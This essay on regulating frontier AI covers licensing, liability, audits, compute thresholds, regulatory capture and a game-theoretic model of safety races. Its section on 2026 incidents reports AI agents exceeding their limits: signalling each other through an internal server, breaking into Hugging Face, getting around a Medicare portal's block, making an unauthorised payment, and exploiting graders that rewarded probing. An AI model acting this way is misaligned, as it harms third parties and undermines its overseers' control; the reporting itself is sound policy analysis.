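# Regulating AI without recklessness or overcentralised control

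## The two dangers and the tools regulators have

Artificial intelligence (AI) regulation means the laws, standards and official orders governments use to influence how companies build, test and release AI systems. Much of the dispute over it concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Supporters of rules argue that AI can harm people outside the companies that build it, while opponents worry that officials may misuse their enforcement powers and that large companies may gain influence over those officials. Both arguments have force, and reducing one danger can easily increase the other.

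### Costs that fall on outsiders

A developer that skips the last month of security testing on a model that is good at finding software flaws gains a month of sales. If criminals then use the model to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients suffer, although they bought nothing from the developer and had no say in its schedule. Economists call this an externality, a harm that falls on people other than those who profit from the activity. A developer can do this without malice, because the hospital's loss does not appear in the developer's accounts and a rival that skips the same month gets ahead.

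*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) lists externalities, coordination failures, unequal information and risks to a whole system among the standard reasons for regulation. A race between AI developers arguably involves all four.

### Three ways the cure can fail

A rule that forces the developer to run the test may still leave society worse off, because useful products may arrive late or never. This is the failure of stagnation. The usual example is medicine, where critics have complained of a "drug lag" ever since Congress tightened drug approval in 1962 (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, *The Digital Gorilla*, 2026). *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) reports that the American drug regulator took a median of 2.8 years to review an application between 1986 and 1992. By 2018 the median for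 standard applications was 10.1 months, though the agency may have saved some of that time by accepting weaker evidence. An AI model reviewed for 2.8 years would no longer be at the frontier when the review ended.

Entrenched monopoly is a separate failure that can happen even when approvals come quickly. Vipra and Korinek (2023) point out in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* that compliance involves large fixed costs. If a set of rules costs every developer $5 million a year, a company with revenue of $10 billion spends 0.05% of it on compliance, while a start-up with revenue of $10 million spends half. The large company may come to like the rules and may also help write them. This can lead to regulatory capture, in which regulation is bent to serve the firms it is meant to restrain. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that capture is normal, because a few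 firms with a great deal at stake will always lobby harder than millions of consumers who each have little at stake. Capture can happen without bribery. Carvão and colleagues note that regulators often depend on the industry for expertise, and that staff move between the two.

Other interest groups can also shape the rules in their favour. Dean Ball, an American policy analyst, argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that AI threatens the income of universities, doctors, lawyers, banks and media companies, and that they would all lobby a central regulator. If they succeeded, the result would look more like stagnation than monopoly.

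The remaining failure is arbitrary or oppressive state power. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) calls this the inverse of capture and describes how a regulator might use safety reports to spy on companies' capabilities, press companies to cooperate with intelligence services, demand hidden access to their systems, or punish a laboratory that has fallen out of political favour. Advocates of strict rules worry about this too. Anderljung and colleagues, who proposed licensing for frontier developers in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), conceded that the power to block a model has "real potential for abuse" by narrow political interests and corrupt or authoritarian governments.

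### Harris's narrow path

Tristan Harris, a technologist known for his warnings about social media, sets out the dilemma plainly in his TED talk *The Narrow Path* (2025). Under the approach he calls "Let It Rip", AI's power spreads to everyone: governments deregulate, developers give their models away, and every 16-year-old can download the latest one. Because no responsibility comes with that power, he expects "chaos", with floods of deepfakes, more fraud, easier hacking and dangerous new uses of biology. Under "Lock It Down", a few trusted organisations hold the technology under heavy regulation. He expects this to lead to "dystopia", with extreme concentrations of wealth and power, and mass surveillance in authoritarian states. He describes a narrow path between the two, on which power comes with matching responsibility at every level.

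Harris's talk is more a diagnosis of the problem than a plan for solving it. The first steps it proposes are modest: limits on manipulative AI companions for children, product liability, protection for whistleblowers, and a campaign against pervasive surveillance. They leave open who should keep a dangerous model off the market, and how.

He also treats centralisation as one thing. He puts "states or ultra-wealthy corporations" on the same axis, though the checks on them are quite different. If a company withholds a model, a competitor may sell one instead. A regulatory agency has no competitors, but a legislature wrote its mandate and sets its budget, and in most democracies the agency must give reasons that a court can examine. A president's office can act within a day, sometimes without any published standard, and courts tend to defer to it when it invokes national security. Parra-Orlandoni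 and colleagues do separate the state from private enterprise, as two holders of power that need different restraints. But they group all governmental institutions together, and for AI it matters a good deal which of them holds the power.

### Five tools, from the lightest to the heaviest

Regulators have more choices than letting AI rip and locking it down. They first have to find a tool that suits the harm, and then decide how strong it should be. Guha and colleagues argue, for example, that concern about emissions from the computers that train AI is a better reason for a general carbon tax than for a tax on AI computing. The tools below differ mainly in who makes the decision and whether they make it before or after the harm.

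Liability is the lightest tool. A court decides after the harm whether the developer must pay, and the prospect of paying gives the developer a reason to take care. The economist Steven Shavell argued in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983) that the choice between liability and safety rules depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run. Developers know their models better than officials do, which favours liability, but their limited ability to pay often favours safety rules. Shavell examined that difficulty in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986).

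Suppose a company has assets of $1 billion, no insurance, and a model with a 1% chance of causing $50 billion of damage. The expected harm is $500 million, so prevention would be worth up to that much to society. But the company cannot lose more than it owns, so its own expected loss is 1% of $1 billion, or $10 million, and it has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. Liability carries little risk of oppression, but it can leave the recklessness in place, especially where the possible disaster is largest. Shavell argued in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984) that society generally does better with liability and rules together than with either alone.

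According to *Three Ceilings* (2026), the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in October 2025, leaving most AI liability claims to national law, while a revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability (liability without proof of fault) to software from December 2026.

A disclosure rule requires a company to publish its safety plans or report incidents, but lets the company decide whether to release its model. Customers may then leave, investors may sell, and legislators may act on what they read. Registration is similar, except that the developer files the information with the government. Both cost much less than licensing, and when they fail, it is usually because they change too little. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) observes that companies have legitimate reasons to keep many safety details confidential, that outsiders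 often lack the expertise to interpret the rest, and that firms in other industries have a poor record of checking their own work. Registration can also turn into licensing. Guha and colleagues cite the American scheme for pesticides, where "registration" requires an official evaluation and is a licence in all but name.

In an outside audit, an independent expert gets access to a company's staff and to non-public information, such as training records and the inside of the model, and checks whether the company's claims are true and its practices good enough. The audit may start before a release and continue after it, since developers change their systems constantly. Whether a bad result can stop a developer depends on the law behind the audit. Under some proposals, the government would license private auditors, called independent verification organisations, to judge whether a developer's safety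 measures are adequate.

The main risk with auditing is that AI companies capture their auditors. Brundage and colleagues warn that when auditors compete for contracts from the companies they examine, auditing can become "rubber stamping", as they say financial auditing did before the 2008 crisis. Insurers, a fund run by the regulator, or an industry levy could pay for audits instead. There is little evidence on these alternatives, and Brundage and colleagues don't yet recommend any of them. Auditors are also scarce. They estimate that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI at the start of 2026. A small start-up that could not manage even a basic audit might also drop its product.

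Licensing forbids an activity, such as releasing a model, until an authority approves it. Its great attraction is that the government, rather than the company, makes the decision, and does so before any harm occurs. This also exposes licensing to all three failures at once. Delays in approval bring stagnation. The cost of an application favours incumbents. Guha and colleagues report a median cost of $1.141 billion to bring a new drug to market, and warn that onerous AI licences could amount to a partial ban. Officials can also refuse a licence for bad reasons.

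Some kinds of licence give officials more room than others to act for bad reasons. A vaccine manufacturer knows in advance what studies it must submit. Other regimes, such as American export licensing, let officials decide case by case. A fixed test is hard to write for AI, which pushes regulators towards case-by-case decisions. Engineers can base a car's crash test on real crashes, but a general-purpose model has no single use for a test to imitate. Its developer also keeps updating it, and someone has to decide when an update is large enough to need a new licence. Licensing can even exist de facto, when companies wait for government approval that no law requires.

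A ban prohibits an activity outright. A legislature, a treaty or an executive order imposes it in advance, and no safety evidence from an individual developer will lift it. The most obvious risk is stagnation. The next is greater state power, since somebody must watch for violations. Advocates often propose bans as ceilings on the computation used to train a model. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which give numerical ceilings. These range from 10^24 to 10^27 floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic). Two of the four would require licensing or monitoring from 10^25 FLOP and prohibit training only above 10^27. The lower ceilings are severe, given that OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, as the research group Epoch AI estimates.

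### Where a rule starts to apply

Those ceilings are one use of a compute threshold, a quantity of training computation above which a rule applies. Lawmakers also use thresholds to impose lighter duties. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above 10^25 FLOP, and an American executive order, since revoked, required reports above 10^26. Computation is a proxy for capability, which is harder to measure precisely. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) explains that a threshold has the advantage of exempting smaller training runs, and that it should rise over time so that it covers only a few systems.

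A fixed training-compute threshold will cover more and more models over time. Epoch AI counted 33 models above 10^25 FLOP in a list that runs to about mid-2025, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast on the website of the research centre GovAI, projects between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. A fixed threshold can also miss capable models. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, stresses that much of a model's ability now comes from computation during use, which a training threshold ignores. Revenue and spending are possible substitutes, but they would also produce errors. Brundage and colleagues prefer to define the frontier by performance, as any model no more than a year behind the best. That definition is closer to what matters, but it is harder for a company to predict whether its model will meet it.

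### Six questions for any scheme

A tool's name is only a partial guide to how it will work, since registration can amount to licensing, and licensing can amount to a ban. The answers to six questions are a better guide.

1. What triggers the rule? It may be computation, revenue, a measured capability, or an official's judgement that a particular model is dangerous.
2. Who can stop a release: the company itself, an auditor, an agency, a court or a head of government?
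3. Is the standard public? A developer can prepare for a test it has read. Without one, a refusal on safety grounds and a refusal out of spite look the same from outside.
4. Who can overturn the decision, and how fast? Victory in court after two years is worth little to a company whose model was at the frontier for one.
5. What does the rule cost a small developer? The total for the industry says little about this, because the fixed part of the cost does the damage.
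6. When does it end? The Collingridge dilemma, named after the scholar who described it in 1980, is that officials can steer a technology easily only while they know little about its effects, and by the time they know more it has become costly to change. Early rules are therefore partly guesses. A sunset clause, which ends a rule on a set date unless legislators renew it, makes them look at the guess again.

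## Why AI companies cut corners: a model of the race and the incidents of 2026

Whether a developer skips safety testing to get ahead depends on what its rivals do, how much it stands to win and how likely the shortcut is to end in disaster. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses these factors in a mathematical model of an AI race. In the model, competition produces too little safety only for a middle range of risks, contrary to the usual view that it always does. Outside that range, a safety rule either changes nothing or leaves the developers worse off.

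### The race as a game

In the simplest version, two developers race to dominate some field of AI. Each one either follows safety procedures in every round of development or ignores them in every round. Seven quantities describe the race:

- W is the number of rounds a safe developer needs to finish.
- B is the prize for finishing first.
- b is the income that the market offers in each round for intermediate products.
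- c is the cost of safety in each round, which only a safe developer pays.
- s is the speed of an unsafe developer, if a safe one has speed 1. An unsafe developer finishes in W/s rounds.
- p_r is the disaster risk, the probability that an unsafe developer suffers a setback that wipes out its earnings.
- p_fo is the probability, in each round, that somebody finds out about the unsafe practices. The developer then earns nothing from the market in that round.

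The developers divide the market in proportion to their speed, which gives four possible incomes per round:

- Two safe developers each earn b/2 − c.
- Two unsafe developers each earn (1 − p_fo²) × b/2. Each gets half the market when both escape detection, and all of it when only the rival fails to.
- An unsafe developer facing a safe one earns (1 − p_fo) × sb/(s + 1).
- A safe developer facing an unsafe one earns p_fo × b + (1 − p_fo) × b/(s + 1) − c.

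The prize is added to these earnings. Two safe developers finish together and share it, so each averages B/(2W) per round. Two unsafe developers also share it, but they finish s times sooner, so each averages sB/(2W). An unsafe developer racing a safe one takes the whole prize, averaging sB/W, and the safe one gets none of it. The model then multiplies an unsafe developer's total by (1 − p_r), because a disaster would destroy everything it has earned.

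Han and colleagues model a population of 100 such developers, who meet in pairs and tend to copy whoever earns more. Roughly, a strategy takes over if it earns more than the other against an equal mix of safe and unsafe rivals.

### Three zones of risk

Suppose the prize is close, with B = 10,000 and W = 100. The prize is then worth 100 per round, while the market offers only 4, and market income and the cost of safety hardly matter. If unsafe developers are one and a half times as fast (s = 1.5), the developer named first in each column has the following expected prize money per round.

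| Disaster risk | Safe against safe | Unsafe against unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50 | 60 | 120 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 50 | 30 | 60 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 7.5 | 15 | 0 |

At a risk of 0.2, two unsafe developers do better than two safe ones, and unsafe development also spreads by imitation. Han and colleagues call this the innovation zone. At a risk of 0.9, in what they call the compliance zone, safety is better for both developers and spreads without any help. A risk of 0.6 falls in the dilemma zone. Both developers do better if both are safe (50 each) than if both are unsafe (30 each), but each earns more by being unsafe whatever the rival does. An unsafe developer gets 60 instead of 50 if the rival is safe, and 30 instead of nothing if the rival is unsafe.

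The same arithmetic puts the dilemma zone between p_r = 0.33 and p_r = 0.78 when s = 1.5. Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones when B/(2W) exceeds (1 − p_r) × sB/(2W), which requires a p_r above 1 − 1/s, or 0.33. For safety to spread by imitation, B/(2W) + 0 has to exceed (1 − p_r) × (sB/W + sB/(2W)), which requires a p_r above 1 − 1/(3s), or 0.78.

Retaliation doesn't shrink the dilemma zone. Han and colleagues add a third type of developer, which starts safe and then copies its rival's last move. When the prize is near, an unsafe rival is already ahead by the time the copying starts. More competitors make the problem worse. With five developers in each race, the zone stretches from 0.33 to 0.94, because a single unsafe developer can take the prize from all the safe ones.

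### Why a rule for every race can backfire

In the dilemma zone, a safety rule raises each developer's payoff from 30 to 50 per round. In the compliance zone it changes nothing, and in the innovation zone it lowers the payoff from 60 to 50. This is why the published version, *To Regulate or Not*, warns that rules covering all conditions of risk and timing may not have the effect regulators expect.

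The result changes when the prize is far off. If the race takes a million rounds, the prize is worth only 0.01 per round and payoffs depend almost entirely on the market. With a safety cost of 1, a detection probability of 0.5 and a disaster risk of 0.2, two safe developers earn 1 each and two unsafe ones earn 1.2 each. But a safe developer facing an unsafe one earns 1.8, because it has the whole market to itself whenever its rival is caught, while the unsafe one earns 0.96. Each developer therefore does better by choosing safety whatever its rival does, even though both would earn more if both took the risk. Han and colleagues conclude that in such a case a government should encourage risk-taking, for instance by monitoring less.

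That advice depends on measuring welfare as the developers' average payoff, which leaves out customers and bystanders. In the example just given, safety consumes half of each safe developer's share of the market and benefits nobody outside the race, so less of it looks better. The innovation zone has the same weakness. At a disaster risk of 0.2 with a near prize, two unsafe developers together expect 120 per round and two safe ones 100. If the expected damage to everyone else is more than 20 per round, society is worse off with the unsafe developers, and a rule would be justified. Han and colleagues did test disasters that also hit the safe rival, and the thresholds for a near prize did not change, but the victims in that version were still competitors in the race.

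Two other assumptions matter for regulators. The first is that when disaster strikes an unsafe developer, its safe rival doesn't collect the prize either. If the rival could carry on and win, safety would start to spread at a risk of about 0.54 instead of 0.78, and the dilemma zone would be less than half as wide. The second is that a developer that is found out loses market income but can still win the prize. When the prize is near, p_fo therefore appears in neither threshold, and the thresholds don't change even if the developer loses its market income in every later round. This makes publicity a weak deterrent in such a race. An authority that could block the winning product would be a much stronger deterrent, but the model doesn't include one.

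The model also treats s and p_r as fixed numbers. A regulator would have to estimate both to know which zone a race was in, and Han and colleagues had no data from real races to base those estimates on.

### What OpenAI's agents did

The events of 2026 provide some evidence, though it is messy. By mid-October OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its AI agents (models that carry out tasks by operating software). Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that most of the cases date from May or June and that OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later.

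The most serious incident began inside OpenAI's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first sign to 12 May, when an agent in training left a note for other agents on an internal server that supplied software packages. OpenAI had not allowed these agents to communicate, but they turned the server into a message board, and two weeks later they were using it to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, and the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 4 July the agents' traffic crashed the server. OpenAI rebuilt it and restarted its cybersecurity tests.

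In one of those tests, ExploitGym, a model must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks. Agents that were stuck, most of them on these tasks, looked for answers elsewhere. From 10 July they used leaked passwords and unknown security flaws to break into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers and copied four private code repositories.

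Hugging Face's staff had to rebuild the compromised machines, replace credentials and work through a log of more than 17,000 events, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company also advised its users to change their access tokens. When it published this account on 16 July, it did not know whose agents had attacked it. OpenAI worked that out on 20 July and made it public the next day, ten weeks after the first note on the message board.

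The Australian government waited longer to be told. On 18 June an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines requested data from a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The portal refused some of the requests, and the agent found a way around the block. It reached aggregate statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI learned of the breach in August and notified the government on 10 September, 84 days after the event, by emailing a public mailbox that researchers use to report security flaws.

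Associated Press' *OpenAI’s breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* reports that ministers called the breach minor and the information not particularly sensitive, but the government closed the portal and began an inquiry. Ministers were angrier that OpenAI had been slow to report the breach, though the delay apparently broke no rule. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to the Australian parliament that they could choose whether to report such a breach. Both said they would welcome a law requiring them to, and the government now plans one.

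Most of the other cases did less damage. On 26 June a model made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it, and OpenAI found out in September. None of the six cases the company published on 16 September had significant consequences, according to AFP's *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehaviour, vows transparency* (2026). But the number of outsiders involved kept growing. OpenAI told more than 100 organisations that its agents might have affected their systems, and some owners of public wikis had to remove messages agents had left there, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*.

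Nobody outside the companies can tell how complete this record is. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, warns in *Documented AI Agent Incidents* that companies may have missed or withheld much more severe cases.

### Error or competition

Much of what happened in these incidents looks more like ordinary error than like the choice in the race model. In the model, an unsafe developer knowingly takes risks and gains speed by doing so. OpenAI gained nothing from the breach of Hugging Face. The agents' efforts didn't improve their test scores, and the agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. Google, Meta and Anthropic also disclosed incidents, which they traced to tests that somebody had mistakenly left connected to the internet. In Meta's case, an outside testing firm made the mistake.

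The training flaws also look accidental, since no developer wants to teach a model to cheat. OpenAI found that agents in one training run had increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings, and that the grading software had sometimes rewarded them for it.

The decisions around the breach are harder to classify. A company might let an evaluation continue after an alarm because it was in a hurry or because it had misread the alarm. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July crash did not understand what another team had seen in May. That is plausible, but it is also the explanation that suits OpenAI best. The company cut its models off from the live internet during training and evaluation, and extended its monitoring to all of that activity, only after its agents had broken into another company. These measures take money and time, which are c and s in the model of the race.

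Slow disclosure, on the other hand, was at least partly deliberate. OpenAI officials knew that agents had taken over a dormant German wiki and chose not to reveal it, according to a Reuters investigation summarised in Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI replied that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has also pointed to the volume of agent logs that staff must read, as The Indian Express' *US govt sites as targets, evading CAPTCHAs* reports. Even a company with no competitors has an incentive to hide harm from outsiders, and might have kept quiet to protect its reputation.

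Some of OpenAI's later conduct is evidence against a pure race. The newsletter thezvi quotes a report that the company paused the training of its Astra model for two weeks and put a larger training run on hold. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reports that on 28 September OpenAI delayed another release, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers had raised safety concerns. This is consistent with the model of the race if the breach persuaded OpenAI that the disaster risk was higher than it had thought, since safety is in a company's own interest when p_r is high enough. But by then state attorneys general had also begun to ask questions, and several rivals were dealing with embarrassing incidents of their own. A few months of caution after a scandal are weak evidence of how OpenAI behaves in a normal year.

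In the model, a disaster ruins the developer that took the risk, but in the 2026 incidents Hugging Face, the Australian government and the owners of small websites had to do much of the repair work. A company that expects others to bear part of the damage will act as if p_r were lower than it is, and may treat a race in the dilemma zone as if it were in the innovation zone.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

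The best evidence of competitive pressure is Anthropic's decision on 24 February 2026 to drop a safety promise, which the company explained by pointing to competition. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had promised since 2023 to pause development and deployment if its models approached a dangerous level of capability before it had adequate safeguards. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) cites a "collective action problem": if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", a remark that PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* repeats.

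This is the last column of the table, where a safe developer facing an unsafe one gets nothing. Yet Anthropic also concedes in the policy that the situation "has not yet arisen". It gave up the promise because it expected to lose a race, before any rival had forced it to choose. *To Regulate or Not* makes the related point that believing in a race can make it real.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on GovAI's website, argues that Anthropic gave up less than the headlines suggested. Existing safeguards stayed in place, and Anthropic added regular public reports on the risks of its models. The old promise also had an escape clause, which by its second version let the company relax its safeguards if a competitor reached the same capabilities without equivalent ones. For future safeguards, Anthropic used to begin with strict ones and reserve the right to loosen them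 if rivals were lax. Now it begins with weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. In the model's terms, Anthropic used to open with a safe move and then copy its rivals, but for the most expensive safeguards it now waits for them to move first. If every developer did that, none would adopt those safeguards. Williams and Freund also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

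They also report a reason for the change that has little to do with rivals. Under the old policy, Anthropic itself judged whether a model had reached a dangerous level, and it had a motive not to find that one had, because such a finding could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause.

The new policy keeps some conditional promises, which apply when Anthropic can be confident that other developers are taking the same precautions. The model suggests that such promises could work without outside enforcement if the risk of disaster is high enough. At a disaster risk of 0.7, an unsafe developer facing a safe one expects 45 per round, less than the 50 it would get by being safe too, so each developer would keep its promise if it could verify that the other was doing so. At 0.6, the unsafe developer expects 60 and would break its promise even with perfect information, so somebody else would have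 to enforce it. Anthropic's policy says the best arrangement is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough. Williams and Freund reply that a company which believes this should have been pushing harder for regulation.

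## The 2023 proposal to license AI developers, and the charge of regulatory capture

OpenAI asked the American government for outside oversight of AI developers nearly three years before Anthropic wrote that third parties should judge whether a developer's systems are safe. On 16 May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that the country needed a new agency to license the development of AI beyond a certain level of capability. The agency could withdraw the licence from a company that broke safety standards. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, soon proposed much the same thing, according to Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024). Companies rarely ask the government to license them, and critics suspected that these two wanted a licence because their competitors would struggle to get one.

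### What *Frontier AI Regulation* proposed

*Frontier AI Regulation*, which appeared that July, made a detailed case for government intervention, with licensing as one option. Its 24 contributors worked at universities, think tanks and a law firm, but also at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The case rests on three difficulties: a model may have a dangerous ability that nobody predicted, users may get round the safeguards on a released model, and nobody can recall copies that have spread through theft or open release. Because a fine does little about a model that is already on thousands of computers, the paper proposes acting earlier, with a framework of safety standards, visibility for regulators, and enforcement.

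AI researchers, safety experts, academics and consumer representatives would write the standards together and keep revising them. To start, the paper suggests that developers should test each model for dangerous abilities and for whether it reliably does what people intend, let outside experts test it too, restrict its release according to the risk, and reassess it as new information comes in. With strong safeguards, a company might sell an assistant that could help invent vaccines but also predict which germs would evade them. If an assistant could design a pandemic germ and order its manufacture, the company should not release it and should consider deleting it.

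Visibility means that regulators know what developers are building. Companies would register their work and report on it, auditors would check them, and the law would protect employees who disclosed safety problems.

The paper describes increasingly strict ways to enforce the rules. The least strict is for companies to certify themselves voluntarily, but according to the paper, this would probably be too weak for frontier models. A stricter option is a supervisory authority that can investigate and fine companies. The strictest is to require a licence to release a frontier model widely, and possibly another to develop one. The argument for a development licence is that thieves can steal a model before its release, and that companies use models internally long before they sell them.

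Licensing was therefore one option within one of the three blocks. Anderljung and colleagues thought it justified only for the most dangerous AI work, where other approaches looked inadequate. They said that licensing the models of 2023 might burden developers out of proportion to the risk.

The paper also lists ways the plan could go wrong. Early rules might preserve early mistakes or slow down safety research. Regulators might keep adding to the list of dangerous abilities, and companies might move abroad. Licences could concentrate power in the companies that held them, and officials who knew less than those companies could end up serving their interests. The paper suggests subsidies for small developers, a waiting period before officials can work for companies they have regulated, and a computing threshold such as 10^26 FLOP. Since computation is expensive, a company that crosses the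 threshold can probably afford to comply. But the paper leaves open which agency should be able to refuse a licence and who should be able to overrule it, and much of the danger of arbitrary power depends on those two choices.

### Who keeps full access

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, replied within days. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) argues that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model will never do harm, just as nobody can guarantee this of a computer or a pen. In Howard's view, a developer that must guarantee safety will therefore keep the model to itself and offer the public only a narrow service, such as a chatbot. The company's own staff can still retrain the model, study its internals, use it without safeguards and build better models with it. If AI becomes extremely powerful, this greater access could make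 a few companies stronger than any state. People who wanted that power would steal a model, spend about $100 million to train one, or seek jobs at the companies and agencies in control.

Howard would regulate the use of AI instead of its development. Someone who causes harm with a model would be liable, and anyone connecting AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it and sometimes pass a safety check first.

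His warning about unequal access is a good reason not to write rules that restrict the public but not developers' staff. However, the inequality can exist without licensing: OpenAI had already kept GPT-4 private and sold access to it, though no law required this. A licence might entrench that gap, but a development licence could also limit how a company uses a model internally.

Howard's distinction between use and development has held up less well. He wrote that developing a model cannot be harmful, because a model does nothing until somebody uses it. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during OpenAI's own tests, with no customer involved. If a test counts as use, then a rule about use would have to cover tests inside the developer's laboratory, where Howard did not want regulators to go.

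### Whether anyone could enforce it

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubted that licensing would work. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they pointed out that malicious developers would not apply for a licence. The government would have to find them by monitoring data centres, which becomes harder as training gets cheaper. Between 2012 and 2019, the cost of training an image classifier to a given standard fell by a factor of 44. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $2.3 million in seven years.

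Narayanan and Kapoor cite Falcon, one of the best open language models of mid-2023. Its developers used 384 processors for 60 days, or about 553,000 processor-hours. At $1.44 an hour, the lowest cloud price Narayanan and Kapoor found, that comes to about $800,000. They conclude that licensing would delay the spread of any given ability by a few years at most.

They also argue that having fewer developers would be more dangerous. If thousands of apps run on one model, a security flaw in that model exposes them all. If every employer screens applicants with the same model, someone it rejects may not get an interview anywhere. And a few companies would have great influence over what people read and believe.

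These two arguments are in some tension, since a licence that nobody obeys cannot create a monopoly. They can both be true if honest companies obey and criminals don't, which would be a bad result. But licensing only frontier models would be easier to enforce than licensing every model, because few companies can afford to train them. A few years' delay may also be valuable if people use it to repair vulnerable software or to make laboratories screen orders for dangerous DNA. The price argument shows only that a licence's protection would be temporary, not that it would be useless.

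A government that could enforce a licence would still have to decide what to test. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell examine approval regulation, in which a company must run prescribed experiments before the government will license its product. They find several reasons to think a simple copy of this system would suit frontier AI badly.

### A former regulator's view of licences

Tom Wheeler, who wrote the Brookings article, chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2013 to 2017. The FCC oversees more than three million licences to use the radio spectrum. In return for their licences, broadcasters originally accepted duties such as fairness and a diversity of voices, but the industry gradually persuaded the government to weaken or remove many of them. The licences gave their holders market power, which brought political power that they used to protect themselves. Wheeler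 therefore calls licensing anticompetitive and says it enriches incumbents.

He also expected people to evade licensing. The FCC once traced a pirate radio station to a laptop and a transmitter in a Brooklyn attic, and he thought free, modifiable AI models would make "pirate AI" just as easy.

Wheeler called Altman's proposal two-thirds right. He would keep the standards and the specialised agency, and drop the licence. The standards would cover a product's effects and apply to every provider, large or small. His example is Tickle Me Elmo, a talking toy that had to meet FCC limits on radio emissions, but the FCC did not tell the manufacturer how to design it. Industry, government and civil society would draft similar standards for AI, and a new federal agency would approve and enforce them.

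The comparison with radio is only partly convincing. Two stations can't broadcast on the same frequency in the same place, so a radio licence has to exclude somebody, but an AI licence could go to every developer that met the standard. The broadcasters' vanishing duties are more relevant, but they also count against Wheeler's alternative, because an industry that can weaken licence conditions can weaken a standard too. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* warns that a new agency's powers could overlap or conflict with those of the many agencies that already regulate AI in their own fields.

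### How capture works

All three critics feared that the largest companies would use licensing to their advantage. Stigler's theory predicts that they would, because a few firms with much at stake out-lobby the public. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) quotes Stigler's conclusion that, as a rule, "regulation is acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit".

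Regulators of frontier AI also depend on companies for expertise, because the people who best understand a new model usually work for the company that built it. An official who has to ask that company whether a safety test is hard enough will probably end up with a test the company can pass. This can happen even if the company answers honestly, since its engineers may believe in their own methods.

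Staff also move between government and industry. An official who hopes for a job at an AI company has a reason to be lenient, and a company that hires a former official gains contacts and inside knowledge. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) reports, for example, that Cédric O was France's minister for digital affairs and later became a shareholder in and adviser to the French developer Mistral.

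Sincere campaigners can help companies without meaning to. Economists call this the "bootleggers and Baptists" theory, after the Baptists who wanted bans on alcohol for moral reasons and the bootleggers who profited from the bans. R Street, an American free-market think tank, casts advocates of AI safety as the Baptists.

Metcalf's *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025) argues that AI safety rules are especially prone to capture. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, this is because the subject is technical, the stakes are high and a few companies hold most of the power. Surveys find that between 62% and 79% of the public support regulating AI, but this support does not ensure good rules. Metcalf also finds existing proposals for preventing capture insufficient or undeveloped.

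### One rule, two companies

A rule with a fixed compliance cost can raise the profits of a company that has to pay that cost. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose again that a rule costs every developer $5 million a year. One giant has revenue of $10 billion, 100 start-ups have revenue of $10 million each, and all of them keep 20% of revenue as profit. The rule turns each start-up's profit into a loss, and they all close. If a fifth of their combined business moves to the giant, it gains $200 million in revenue and $40 million in profit.

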